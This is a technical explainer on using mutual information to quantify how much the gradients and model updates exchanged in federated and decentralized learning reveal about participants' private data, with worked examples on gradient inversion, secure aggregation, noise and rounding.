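# Measuring how much exchanged messages reveal about private training data: mutual information and related measures

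## Background: what is exchanged in joint training and what mutual information measures

In federated learning, several participants train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant keeps its records on its own machines and sends out only an update computed from them. The update is usually either a gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes with each of its weights, or the change in the weights after some training on the participant's own data. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, since people's photographs and typed messages are often too private to upload. Hospitals have since tried federated learning with patient records.

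Updates depend on the data, so whoever receives them may learn something about the data. Mutual information quantifies this by measuring how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In joint training, the observed quantity is everything the adversary sees, the other is a participant's private data, and the dependency between them is the leakage.

### Training with and without a server

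Training with a server proceeds in rounds. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed a scheme in which the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the participants. Each one computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more records, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

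In the simplest version, participant k computes the gradient gₖ of the average error on its nₖ records at the current weights w. If all participants take part, the server replaces w with w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ, where n is the total number of records and η is a step size. In federated averaging, a participant can take many gradient steps locally before returning its new weights wₖ. This method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds in experiments by McMahan and colleagues. Sending weights instead of a gradient conceals little by itself, because after a single local step, a server that knows the step size can compute the gradient as (w − wₖ)/η.

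Participants can also do without the server. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, describe a network in which every participant holds its own copy of the model and talks only to its neighbours. In each iteration a participant

1. computes a gradient at its own copy, using a random sample of its own data;
2. fetches its neighbours' copies and takes a weighted average of them and its own;
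3. moves that average one step against the gradient.

The copies gradually converge. Removing the central server was meant to speed up training, because the server has to exchange messages with everyone and becomes a bottleneck on a slow network. It also affects privacy, since no single party now receives every update. A neighbour sees only model copies, but one that knew every copy in the average could subtract the average from the participant's next copy and recover the gradient.

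### How a gradient can give back its input

Suppose a hospital trains a logistic model to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. The patient's record is a list of numbers x, the model has weights w and a bias b, and it predicts readmission with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The label ℓ is 1 if the patient did return and 0 otherwise. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for one record has two parts:

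- for the weights, (p − ℓ) x;
- for the bias, p − ℓ.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. For example, if a patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140 was readmitted and the model predicted 0.8, the bias gradient is −0.2 and the weight gradient is (−12.4, −28). Their ratio is (62, 140), and the negative bias gradient shows that the patient was readmitted. The same division recovers x for a linear model with squared error, where w·x + b replaces p, unless the prediction is exactly right and both gradients are zero.

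Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that shared gradients could leak local data to the server in such a system. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, show that for one-record logistic regression, even the difference between two successive gradients is enough to leak the record, since that difference is also a multiple of x. McMahan and colleagues note that if a language model takes as input a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

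This division no longer recovers a record when gradients are averaged over several records. If we add a second patient, aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120, who was not readmitted and for whom the model predicted 0.3, the bias gradients sum to 0.1 and the weight gradients to (−0.4, 8). Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum gives (−4, 80), which matches neither patient.

This protection is less dependable in a neural network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, and a record that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a given neuron in the first layer, the ratio for that neuron exactly equals that record. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) reports that this happens by accident in ordinary batches. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling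 in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends the attack by subtracting each recovered record's contribution from the gradient, which often leaves another record as the only one contributing to some neuron's gradient, and then repeating the process. An attacker who only observed honest training recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. The attack requires a fully connected first layer (one in which every neuron receives every input) followed by ReLU.

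Image classifiers rarely begin that way, so an attacker usually has to search for the image. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, start from a guessed image, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient points in the same direction as the observed one. They recovered recognisable images from deep trained networks, including several from a gradient averaged over 100 images. However, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that such a search will probably fail on modern image architectures, even when the update comes from a single image.

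These findings are compatible because the studies tested different attacks. Valadi and colleagues tested searches on image models and excluded attackers who have a learned model of what the data looks like. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solved equations that a particular first layer makes available, and also recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records. The hospital example is closer to the second case. Two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model together to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient information, and the project went no further. A list of failed attacks is of limited help to a regulator in that position, because the next attack may work differently.

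Attacks that recover the training inputs themselves are called reconstruction attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to decide only whether it was in the training data. Even this can be damaging if everyone in the data has the same disease, because confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

### The semi-honest party

Any statement about leakage must specify an adversary. The usual choice is a semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious or passive. Such a party follows the protocol but tries to infer what it can from what it observes, as defined in *SoK*, a review of secure multiparty computation (protocols for computing on inputs that stay hidden) by De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025). A semi-honest server may store every update and analyse it for years, but it may not alter the model to make the analysis easier.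 Several such parties may pool what they know; those that do are called corrupt, and the rest honest.

An eavesdropper is outside the protocol and reads messages in transit. Encrypting the channels stops an eavesdropper but doesn't protect against a semi-honest server, which is the intended recipient and holds the key. Yu and colleagues still include the eavesdropper in their analysis, arguing that encrypting every message of a long iterative protocol adds a lot of overhead.

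A malicious party breaks the rules, for example by sending false messages or, if it is the server, by handing out weights designed to isolate individual records. With such weights, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many data sets. A leakage figure for a semi-honest server does not apply to a malicious one, because a tampered model produces different gradients. The information a semi-honest party holds at the end is called its view, which *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (2025) defines as its input, its random choices and the messages it received.

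Secure aggregation, a common defence, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the participants' updates and nothing else about them. It does not affect the model's accuracy, but it requires extra communication, and the sum still depends on every participant's data.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the output of a randomised procedure. The procedure satisfies it with parameter ε if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by more than e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1. Participants or the server usually achieve this by adding noise, which reduces accuracy. The limit holds for every possible data set, whereas mutual information is an average.

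### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone has observed anything:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, averaged over the values of Y. Mutual information is the difference:

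I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

For a small example, let two participants each hold one private bit, say whether a patient smokes. The bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Secure aggregation gives the server only their sum, Y. Let X be the first participant's bit. The joint probabilities are:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
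| X = 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Before the server receives the sum Y, H(X) = 1 bit. A sum of 0 or 2 determines X, so no uncertainty remains. A sum of 1 leaves the two values of X equally likely, so one bit of uncertainty remains. Hence H(X|Y) = ¼·0 + ½·1 + ¼·0 = ½ bit, and the leakage is I(X;Y) = ½ bit. This is an average, since the sum reveals X completely half the time and reveals nothing about it the other half.

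Now let the second participant be the adversary. It knows its own bit, Z, and also sees the sum. The right measure is conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about X from Y for someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Z alone gives no information about X, so the first term is 1 bit. Z and the sum together determine X, so the second term is 0. The same message leaks ½ bit to the server and 1 bit to the other participant.

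For continuous data, integrals replace the sums, and the entropies can be negative. Mutual information is still never negative, and it is infinite when the adversary can recover a continuous record exactly.

### Three properties

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Correlation can be zero even when the variables are dependent. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the correlation is zero, but I(X;Y) is about 0.92 bits. Zero leakage therefore means that no function of the view helps guess the secret.

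The chain rule splits the information in several observations into steps:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z).

In the example this gives 1 = 0 + 1. Each term after the first must account for what the adversary already has. Measuring the two observations separately and adding the results would give 0 + ½, half the true figure. The same mistake is easy to make with the rounds of a training run.

Processing a message cannot add information about the secret. Formally, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which is called the data-processing inequality. If the server in the example passes on only whether the sum was zero, the leakage to the recipient is about 0.31 bits, compared with 0.5 bits from the sum itself. An attack is also a kind of processing, so a bound on the leakage of a view limits every attack on that view, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The inequality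 applies only if the view includes everything else the attacker knows about the secret.

McMahan and colleagues appealed to this inequality when they introduced federated learning: updates can never contain more information than the raw data, and in their view will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but its upper bound is all the information in the data set. The one-record logistic model reaches that bound, because division recovers the record from the gradient, so the gradient contains all the information in the record. The second claim is empirical, and testing it requires calculating or estimating the leakage.

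### From perfect secrecy to learning protocols

Claude Shannon defined mutual information in 1948, in a theory of communication over noisy channels, and Robert Fano later named it. In 1949 Shannon applied the theory to ciphers. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the encrypted text is statistically independent of the message, meaning their mutual information is zero. Adding a fresh random key bit to each bit of the message achieves this. Someone who also has the key can recover the whole message, so the mutual information conditional on the key is maximal.

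Most modern cryptography provides computational security, which holds only against an adversary with limited computing power. De Viti and colleagues distinguish this from information-theoretic security, which assumes nothing about the adversary's resources. Mutual information is an information-theoretic measure, so it counts whatever an adversary with unlimited computing power could extract. A message under ordinary encryption can therefore have high mutual information with its plaintext even though nobody could break the encryption in practice.

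Learning protocols usually cannot aim for zero leakage, since training is meant to produce a model that depends on the data. One response is to require that nothing leaks beyond an agreed output. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) uses conditional mutual information to state its aim that the server learn nothing about the participants' gradients beyond their final aggregate and certain distances the protocol needs.

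Other researchers measure how much information leaks. Yu and colleagues use mutual information to compare training with and without a server, and so does *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (Ji, Heusdens and colleagues, 2024). *FedAttr* (2026) applies the approach to language models. It studies joint fine-tuning in which the server can form a noisy estimate of one participant's update from securely aggregated sums. It bounds the mutual information between this estimate and the true update, extending a framework that Elkordy and co-authors published in 2023.

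## Defining the secret and the adversary's view

A leakage figure depends on which secret and which adversary the analyst chooses. In the two-bit example above, the same sum leaked half a bit to the server and a whole bit to the other participant. Choosing a different secret can change the figure just as much.

### One record, a dataset or an update

Suppose a hospital trains on a dataset D of 1,000 patient records and sends an update U. The secret could be all of D, a single record, a sensitive attribute such as a diagnosis, the update itself, or the membership bit, which is 1 if a particular patient's record is in D and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues list reconstruction, membership inference, and property inference, which targets attributes such as age or gender. They treat a participant's inputs as the secret, so they test their results mainly against reconstruction. Their figure leaves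 out the labels, although the label in the readmission model is also a medical fact.

Analysts often prefer the update, because they can treat it as a vector with a roughly Gaussian distribution. If the adversary's view V depends on the dataset only through the update, the data-processing inequality gives

I(D;V) ≤ I(U;V).

A small leakage about the update then guarantees a small leakage about the data. The condition fails if the hospital also sends something else computed from D, such as the number of records, which the server needs for a weighted average. U must then include that number. The converse is false. If the hospital adds random noise to its update and sends the result openly, the server knows the noisy update completely but may learn almost nothing about the patients.

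*FedAttr* takes one participant's update in one round as the secret and conditions on everything from earlier rounds. Adding up these terms over several rounds does not always bound the leakage about the participant's data. Suppose that in round one the server receives the sum of two hospitals' private bits, and in round two only the second hospital takes part and sends its bit again. The leakage about the first hospital's updates is half a bit in round one and zero in round two, when it sends no update. But the server can subtract the second hospital's bit from the sum and recover the first hospital's bit exactly. The second message reveals something about the first hospital's data without passing through that hospital's update, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies.

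A record, an attribute and a given patient's membership are all functions of the dataset D, so a bound on I(D;V) also limits how many bits the view V reveals about each of them. Expressing the bound as a percentage of the dataset's total information can mislead. If D consists of 1,000 independent yes-or-no diagnoses, each equally likely to be yes or no, one leaked bit is 0.1% of the total but may be one patient's entire diagnosis.

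The adversary's view can leak little about each record and still leak a lot about the dataset. If the view shows only whether two patients have the same diagnosis, it leaks nothing about either patient alone but one bit about the pair. Anyone who already knows one diagnosis then learns the other.

Leakage about whether a person is in the training data cannot exceed the entropy of that membership bit. If the attacker initially gives the person a 1% chance of being in the data, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so a leakage of 0.08 bits is complete disclosure.

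Some published figures treat the model's weights as the secret, rather than the training data. *SenseCrypt* (2025) encrypts only a model's most sensitive weights and measures the mutual information between all the weights and the unencrypted ones. Since the unencrypted weights are part of the full set, this quantity equals their entropy. Random, untrained weights would also score highly, so the figure can't show how much anyone learns about a training record.

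### What the adversary holds

The view must include everything the adversary could use. Its main parts are these:

| Adversary | Contents of the view |
|---|---|
| Server that receives updates openly | Every update and record count, the models it sent out, and who took part in each round |
| Server using secure aggregation | Masked updates, the encrypted messages it relays, who dropped out, and the sum |
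| Single participant | Its own data and random choices, and every model it receives; without a server, its neighbours' messages |
| Colluding group | Everything its members hold, including their keys |
| Eavesdropper | Every message on an unencrypted channel; on an encrypted one, who writes to whom, when and how much |

Each of them usually also knows the public settings, such as the model's architecture, the step size and the number of participants.

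The entry for secure aggregation assumes that the server cannot break the participants' encryption. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each participant adds random masks to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum. Participants also send each other encrypted shares of their secrets through the server. A server with unlimited computing power could decrypt these shares and remove the masks, so the mutual information between an update and the server's full view is as high as if the participants had sent their updates unmasked. The half bit in the two-bit example is correct only if the encryption holds, which lets an analyst treat the sum as the server's whole view.

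For a single participant, Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Private Distributed Averaging Consensus*, write out the whole list. Their participants compute an average without a server. Each one first splits its value into random-looking fragments that add up to the value and sends them to its neighbours. The view of a curious participant up to time t contains

- its own value;
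- the random fragments it generated;
- the fragments it received;
- every value its neighbours sent up to time t.

They assume that participants don't collude, so their result doesn't cover two neighbours who compare notes.

Collusion can undo a protection that works by dividing information. *FastSecAgg* (2020) therefore considers the joint view of the server and colluding participants, up to a set number, including their internal state and messages. *ERIS* (2026) instead bounds the leakage to a single aggregator. Each participant keeps a fraction p of the n coordinates of its update and splits them into shards, one for each of A aggregators. Over T rounds, the leakage about a participant's dataset to one aggregator is at most nTpC/A, where C caps the information in a single coordinate. With ten aggregators, the bound is a tenth of what it would be with one. If five of the ten pool their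 shards, the bound rises to half, and an eavesdropper on all of a participant's connections removes the reduction entirely. C depends on the model, the data and the training, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating an absolute number of bits.

The adversary's view also has to cover the whole of training. Li, Heusdens and Christensen (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation*, distinguish the leakage in one iteration from the cumulative leakage, which they calculate from all the messages jointly. The cumulative leakage is at least as large as the leakage in any single iteration, and it can be much larger. For example, if a participant sends its private bit masked by a random bit in one iteration and sends the random bit in the next, neither message leaks anything alone, but the two together reveal the private bit.

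Later messages sometimes reveal nothing more about the private data. If participants add noise to their values once and then only average the noisy values, all later messages are computed from the initial ones alone. In training, however, participants compute a new gradient from their data in every round, so later messages can reveal more.

### Unavoidable leakage

Some leakage would remain even if no messages passed between the participants. Imagine that they all hand their data to a trusted third party, which computes the agreed function and returns each participant's output. The corrupt participants still have their own data S_C and their outputs Y_C. About the data Sᵢ of an honest participant i, these carry

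I(Sᵢ; S_C, Y_C).

Li, Gundersen and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Processing*, show that this is a lower bound for every protocol with the same output. A real protocol leaves the corrupt participants with S_C and Y_C too, along with other messages and random choices M. By the chain rule,

I(Sᵢ; V) = I(Sᵢ; S_C, Y_C) + I(Sᵢ; M | S_C, Y_C).

The last term is what the protocol itself adds, and it can't be negative. Cryptographers show that it is zero by constructing a simulator, an algorithm that generates M with the right probabilities from S_C and Y_C alone. If a simulator exists, M gives the corrupt participants no information about the secret beyond what they would have had anyway.

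The lower bound on leakage may be as large as the secret itself. Li, Gundersen and colleagues give the example of a function that permutes the inputs. With three participants, B might receive A's data, C receive B's, and A receive C's. If B is corrupt, it learns A's secret from its own output, and no protocol that computes this function correctly can prevent that. If the participants' data are independent, B learns nothing about C's data, so the lower bound is zero for C even though it is the entire secret for A.

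Li, Heusdens and Christensen use a less artificial example, salaries. Suppose five colleagues compute their average salary, which is 50,000. A corrupt colleague who earns 40,000 can calculate that the other four earn 5 × 50,000 − 40,000 = 210,000 in total. Any protocol that gives the exact average reveals the sum of the honest salaries to an adversary who knows how many people took part. If four of the five collude, they learn the fifth person's salary.

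Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measure this leakage, motivated by Boston's gender pay gap surveys. They prove that an attacker can't learn more by entering a different salary, since it can always subtract its own input. The number of honest contributors does matter. With a typical salary distribution, six honest contributors (including the target) keep the leakage below 5% of the target's entropy, and 25 keep it to 1%.

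With six honest contributors, the absolute loss is about 0.13 bits, by the formula for sums in the next section. The percentages are less reliable because Baccarini and colleagues divide by the entropy of a continuous variable, which depends on the unit of money. A unit a thousand times smaller adds about 10 bits to that entropy, so the same loss falls from roughly 4% of the entropy to 1%.

Repeating the computation is a bigger risk. If the same people compute a second average without the target, the difference between the two sums is the target's salary, even though each computation alone reveals only what can be inferred from its output. In an example with ten other honest contributors, when half of them change between two computations, the second adds about 31% to the loss from the first.

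In model training, the analyst also has to decide what the agreed output is. If it includes the sum of updates in every round, secure aggregation causes no leakage beyond what is unavoidable. If the participants agreed to reveal only the final model, the intermediate sums count as extra leakage.

### When the lower bound includes the messages

Some researchers judge protocols against a higher lower bound on leakage than a trusted third party would give, because they rule out such a party. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) considers networks without a server, where corrupt participants may separate the honest ones into groups. If five participants stand in a line and the middle one is corrupt, a trusted third party would let it learn the total of the other four values. In the network, it learns the total of each pair under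 any exact protocol. If all of an honest participant's neighbours are corrupt, its value is fully revealed to them.

The proof lets the adversary try inputs and random choices for one group until it finds some that reproduce every message it saw. This search needs unlimited computing power, so encryption between the two groups could still hide the separate totals in practice.

*When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (Yu, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) adds an eavesdropper who reads every message. If the participants compute a maximum, the eavesdropper also learns who holds it. If they compute a median, the eavesdropper learns whether each participant's value is above, below or at the median. The paper counts this extra information as unavoidable, so a protocol for the maximum can meet its standard of optimality while revealing one participant's exact value and identity. This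 is partly due to the decision to send messages unencrypted.

### Is "perfect" privacy a misleading name?

Li, Gundersen and colleagues say that a protocol achieves perfect individual privacy if its leakage equals the unavoidable leakage, and the unavoidable leakage is less than the whole secret. The permutation with a corrupt receiver doesn't qualify, because its unavoidable leakage is the whole secret. If the agreed output were a list of everybody's salary, rounded to the nearest hundred, a protocol that revealed only this list would qualify, because the last two digits stay uncertain.

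The name "perfect" is a reasonable description of the protocol, since no other way of computing the same output could leak less, but it is misleading as an assurance to the people whose salaries are on the list. They would need to know how large the unavoidable leakage is and whether they should agree to the output at all. Adding noise to the output lowers the unavoidable leakage, so a perfect protocol with an exact output can leak more than an imperfect one with a noisy output.

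*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) defines perfect security as zero mutual information. Because the protocol is meant to reveal a sum, this must mean that the messages reveal nothing more once the sum is known.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Privacy-Preserving Distributed Median Consensus*, define perfect privacy as zero total leakage and argue that a participant has it if the numbers it sends never equal its private value. This can't be right in general, because the median itself reveals information about the private values. If three participants each hold a fair, independent bit, the median is the majority value, and each participant's bit matches it with probability 3/4. The median alone therefore leaks about 0.19 bits about each participant's value. The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with the 2025 paper,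 corrects this by counting the information revealed by the median and by each participant's position relative to it.

### Conditioning and correlated data

The adversary's own data always belong in the analysis, but they can enter it in two ways. The chain rule gives

I(Sᵢ; S_C, Y_C) = I(Sᵢ; S_C) + I(Sᵢ; Y_C | S_C).

The first term on the right is what the corrupt participants could infer from their own data before the computation began. It is zero if the data are independent, so the total differs from the conditional figure only when the data are correlated. For example, someone whose brother takes part in a genetic study already knows a good deal about the brother's genome. A participant deciding whether to join needs the conditional figure, which measures what the study adds. The total measures how much the person knows at the end, so it is the figure to use when assessing how exposed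 the brother is.

*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) makes a related split of the leakage about an organisation that trains with others. One part comes from the other organisations' data, which may resemble its own. The organisation can't reduce this part by adding noise to its messages, so the privacy mechanism has to control the rest.

Correlations among honest participants also matter, because each participant's data helps mask the others' in a sum. If the two bits in the earlier example are always equal, the sum is 0 or 2 and leaks the whole bit to the server. If they are always opposite, the sum is always 1 and leaks nothing. Assuming independence can therefore understate the leakage. A later section discusses how correlated data also complicate the comparison with differential privacy.

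### What a published figure should state

Readers can interpret a leakage figure only if they know the choices behind it. For the half bit that leaked to the server, a complete statement would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret and its entropy | The first participant's bit; 1 bit |
| Prior | Both bits fair and independent |
| Adversary | Semi-honest server; no colluding participants; encryption assumed to hold |
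| View | The sum, from a single round |
| Conditioning | None, because the server has no data of its own |
| Agreed output and unavoidable leakage | The sum; ½ bit |
| Kind of figure | Exact mutual information (neither a bound nor an estimate), in bits |

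## Calculating leakage when the distributions are known

We got the half bit in the two-bit example by counting four cases. Gradients and weights are continuous, so we can't count cases, but two short formulas give the leakage if the data follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). One applies when a participant adds noise to its value, and the other when the value is one term in a sum. Most published leakage figures for joint training are based on one or both of these formulas.

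### Adding Gaussian noise

Let S be a secret number, and suppose its owner sends Z = S + R, where R is independent Gaussian noise. The calculation uses differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx,

where f is the probability density of X. For a Gaussian variable it equals ½ log₂(2πe · var X). The leakage follows in four steps:

1. By definition, I(S;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|S).
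2. For someone who knows S, only the noise in Z is uncertain, so h(Z|S) = h(R).
3. If S is Gaussian, then Z is Gaussian too, with variance var S + var R.
4. The factors 2πe cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

I(S;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + var S / var R).

Li, Gundersen and colleagues also turn the formula round to find the noise that a given target requires. For a target of t bits,

var R = var S / (2^(2t) − 1).

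Suppose blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. The noise needed to protect one reading is then:

| Target leakage | Noise variance relative to the secret's | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.33 | 12 mmHg |
| 0.5 bits | 1 | 20 mmHg |
| 0.1 bits | 6.7 | 52 mmHg |
| 0.01 bits | 72 | 169 mmHg |

For small targets the required variance is roughly 0.72/t times the secret's, so a tenth of the leakage costs about ten times the variance.

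These figures hold for a single message. If the owner sends the same reading again with fresh noise, the recipient can average the two messages, which halves the noise variance. A leakage of 0.1 bits from one message becomes 0.19 bits after two messages and 2 bits after 100. This is less than 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits because later messages partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

### One term in a sum

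With secure aggregation, the other participants' terms in the sum act as noise. If the m terms are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the noise has m − 1 times the variance of the secret, and the first formula becomes

I(Sᵢ; S₁ + … + Sₘ) = ½ log₂(m/(m − 1)).

m counts only the honest participants, including the target, because an adversary can subtract the corrupt participants' terms from the sum. The formula gives the 0.13 bits quoted earlier for the salaries of six honest participants, and 0.085 bits for nine. For large m, the leakage is about 1/(2m) nats, or 0.72/m bits. Li, Yu and colleagues apply the same formula to each group of honest participants that corrupt ones cut off from the rest of a network, as the next section describes.

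Noise that cancels in the final result can't reduce leakage below what the result itself reveals. Jordan, Li and Heusdens (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimisation Using Stochastic PDMM*, simulated ten participants averaging Gaussian values of variance 1, using masking noise with an initial variance of 10⁸. A value masked by noise of that size would leak about 7 billionths of a bit. But a single corrupt participant can still work out the sum of the other nine values from the exact average, which leaks 0.085 bits about each of them.

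When the terms have unequal variances, the leakage is ½ log₂(1/(1 − q)), where q is the target's share of the sum's variance. In federated averaging, a hospital's share of the variance equals its share of the records if the gradients of individual records are independent and have equal variance. A hospital with half of all records therefore leaks half a bit per coordinate, no matter how many clinics supply the other half. One record among 10,000 leaks about 0.00007 bits per coordinate.

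### Adding up coordinates

An update has one coordinate for each weight in the model, and leakages add up if the coordinates are independent in both the secret and the noise. With 20 honest participants, each coordinate leaks 0.037 bits, which looks negligible, but 1,000 coordinates leak 37 bits:

| Honest participants | Leakage per coordinate | Leakage from 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 500 bits |
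| 9 | 0.085 bits | 85 bits |
| 20 | 0.037 bits | 37 bits |
| 100 | 0.0072 bits | 7.2 bits |

In real gradients the coordinates are correlated, but even strong correlation need not reduce the leakage from a sum. If every participant's update is Gaussian with the same correlations, the leakage is (r/2) log₂(m/(m − 1)), where r is the number of coordinates left after removing any that are exact linear combinations of others. Two coordinates with a correlation of 0.99 still count as two. The difference between them varies little in the target's update, but it varies equally little in everyone else's, so the sum reveals as much about it as about any single coordinate. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same term in its bound for real gradients, which a later section discusses.

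Correlation matters when a participant adds independent noise to each coordinate. For example, suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and receive noise of variance 1. If the coordinates are independent, they leak 1 bit together. If they are always equal, they leak 0.79 bits, because the second message is another noisy copy of the same value. Adding the leakage from each coordinate would then overstate the total.

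Correlated noise causes the opposite error. If a participant saves effort by adding the same random number to two independent coordinates, each message leaks half a bit on its own, but subtracting one message from the other reveals the exact difference between the secrets. The joint leakage is infinite. (Noise can also be correlated on purpose, to fit the output it has to protect, as the section on choosing noise explains.)

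### Why the leakage can be infinite

In the noise formula, leakage grows without limit as the noise variance approaches zero, because a continuous value has infinitely many digits. If S is uniform between 0 and 1, learning its first k binary digits gives k bits of information, so learning S exactly gives infinitely many. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves more generally that if X and f(X) are both continuous variables and f is continuous somewhere, then I(X; f(X)) is infinite.

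Leakage can be infinite even when the secret can't be recovered. Suppose the server learns the exact sum of two patients' blood pressures, which are independent and Gaussian with the same variance. The leakage about the pair is infinite, because the sum fixes one number to unlimited precision, but the leakage about either patient alone is half a bit. The result depends on whether the analyst treats the whole batch or a single record as the secret.

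Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much information a neural network's hidden layers retain about an input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that if a network has no randomness and uses common activation functions, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, it is a constant that does not depend on the network's weights, because different inputs almost always produce different values in the layer.

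Likewise, if no two possible datasets produce the same gradient, a gradient sent openly and without noise leaks the dataset's entire entropy. The calculated leakage is the same whether simple division can invert the gradient or no known attack can. It can distinguish between protocols only if something hides part of the update, such as noise, other participants' terms or coarse rounding.

Differential entropy can't measure how much there is to learn, because it depends on the unit, as it did for the salaries. For the blood pressures above, it is 6.4 bits in mmHg and −3.2 bits in bar. Mutual information doesn't depend on the unit, because it is the difference between two differential entropies and changing the unit shifts both by the same amount.

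### Rounding and percentages of "total information"

Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so in practice every leakage figure is finite. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that a 32-bit number can take at most 2³² values, which caps its entropy at 32 bits. Below that cap, the entropy depends on the rounding. For a number X rounded to the nearest multiple of a small step Δ, it is approximately

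h(X) − log₂ Δ.

Each halving of the step adds about one bit of entropy. Keeping b binary digits after the point means Δ = 2^(−b), so the entropy is about h(X) + b. A blood pressure has an entropy of about 3.0 bits when rounded to the nearest 10 mmHg, 6.4 bits when rounded to the nearest 1 mmHg, and 9.7 bits when rounded to the nearest 0.1 mmHg. If the server receives the stored value, the leakage equals the entropy, although the extra digits hardly matter to the patient.

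With noise, the leakage approaches a limit as the rounding gets finer. The noise that held the leakage to 0.1 bits does so almost exactly at all three step sizes. But 0.1 bits is 3.3%, 1.6% or 1.0% of the reading's entropy, depending on the step size. A hospital could therefore lower its reported percentage from 3.3% to 1.0% by storing two more decimal digits, with almost no change in the leakage itself.

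Gradients are usually stored as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits instead of a fixed step. Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropy of Floating-Point Numbers*, show that the entropy of such a number is approximately

p − ½ + h(X) − E[log₂|X|],

where p is the precision in binary digits and E denotes the average. Multiplying X by a constant leaves this almost unchanged, so the choice of unit no longer matters, but each extra digit of precision still adds a bit. For a Gaussian gradient coordinate with mean zero, the formula gives about p + 2.5 bits. That is 26.5 bits in the standard 32-bit format (p = 24) and 10.5 bits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning (p = 8). The 0.037 bits that leak with 20 participants are therefore 0.14% of the total in one format and 0.35% in the other.

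Percentages also depend on how much data the analyst puts in the denominator. Elkordy and colleagues estimated entropies of 567 bits for an image of a handwritten digit and 1,403 bits for a small colour photograph, and divided their leakage estimates by these. With more than 20 participants training on the photographs, they report leakage per round below 5% when participants send the gradient of one batch, and below 0.1% when they use federated averaging. The first percentage refers to a batch of 32 images and the second to a participant's whole set of 1,000, so the two limits are about 2,200 and 1,400 bits. Most of the fiftyfold difference between the percentages therefore comes from the denominator, and Elkordy and colleagues describe the unnormalised leakage of the two methods as comparable.

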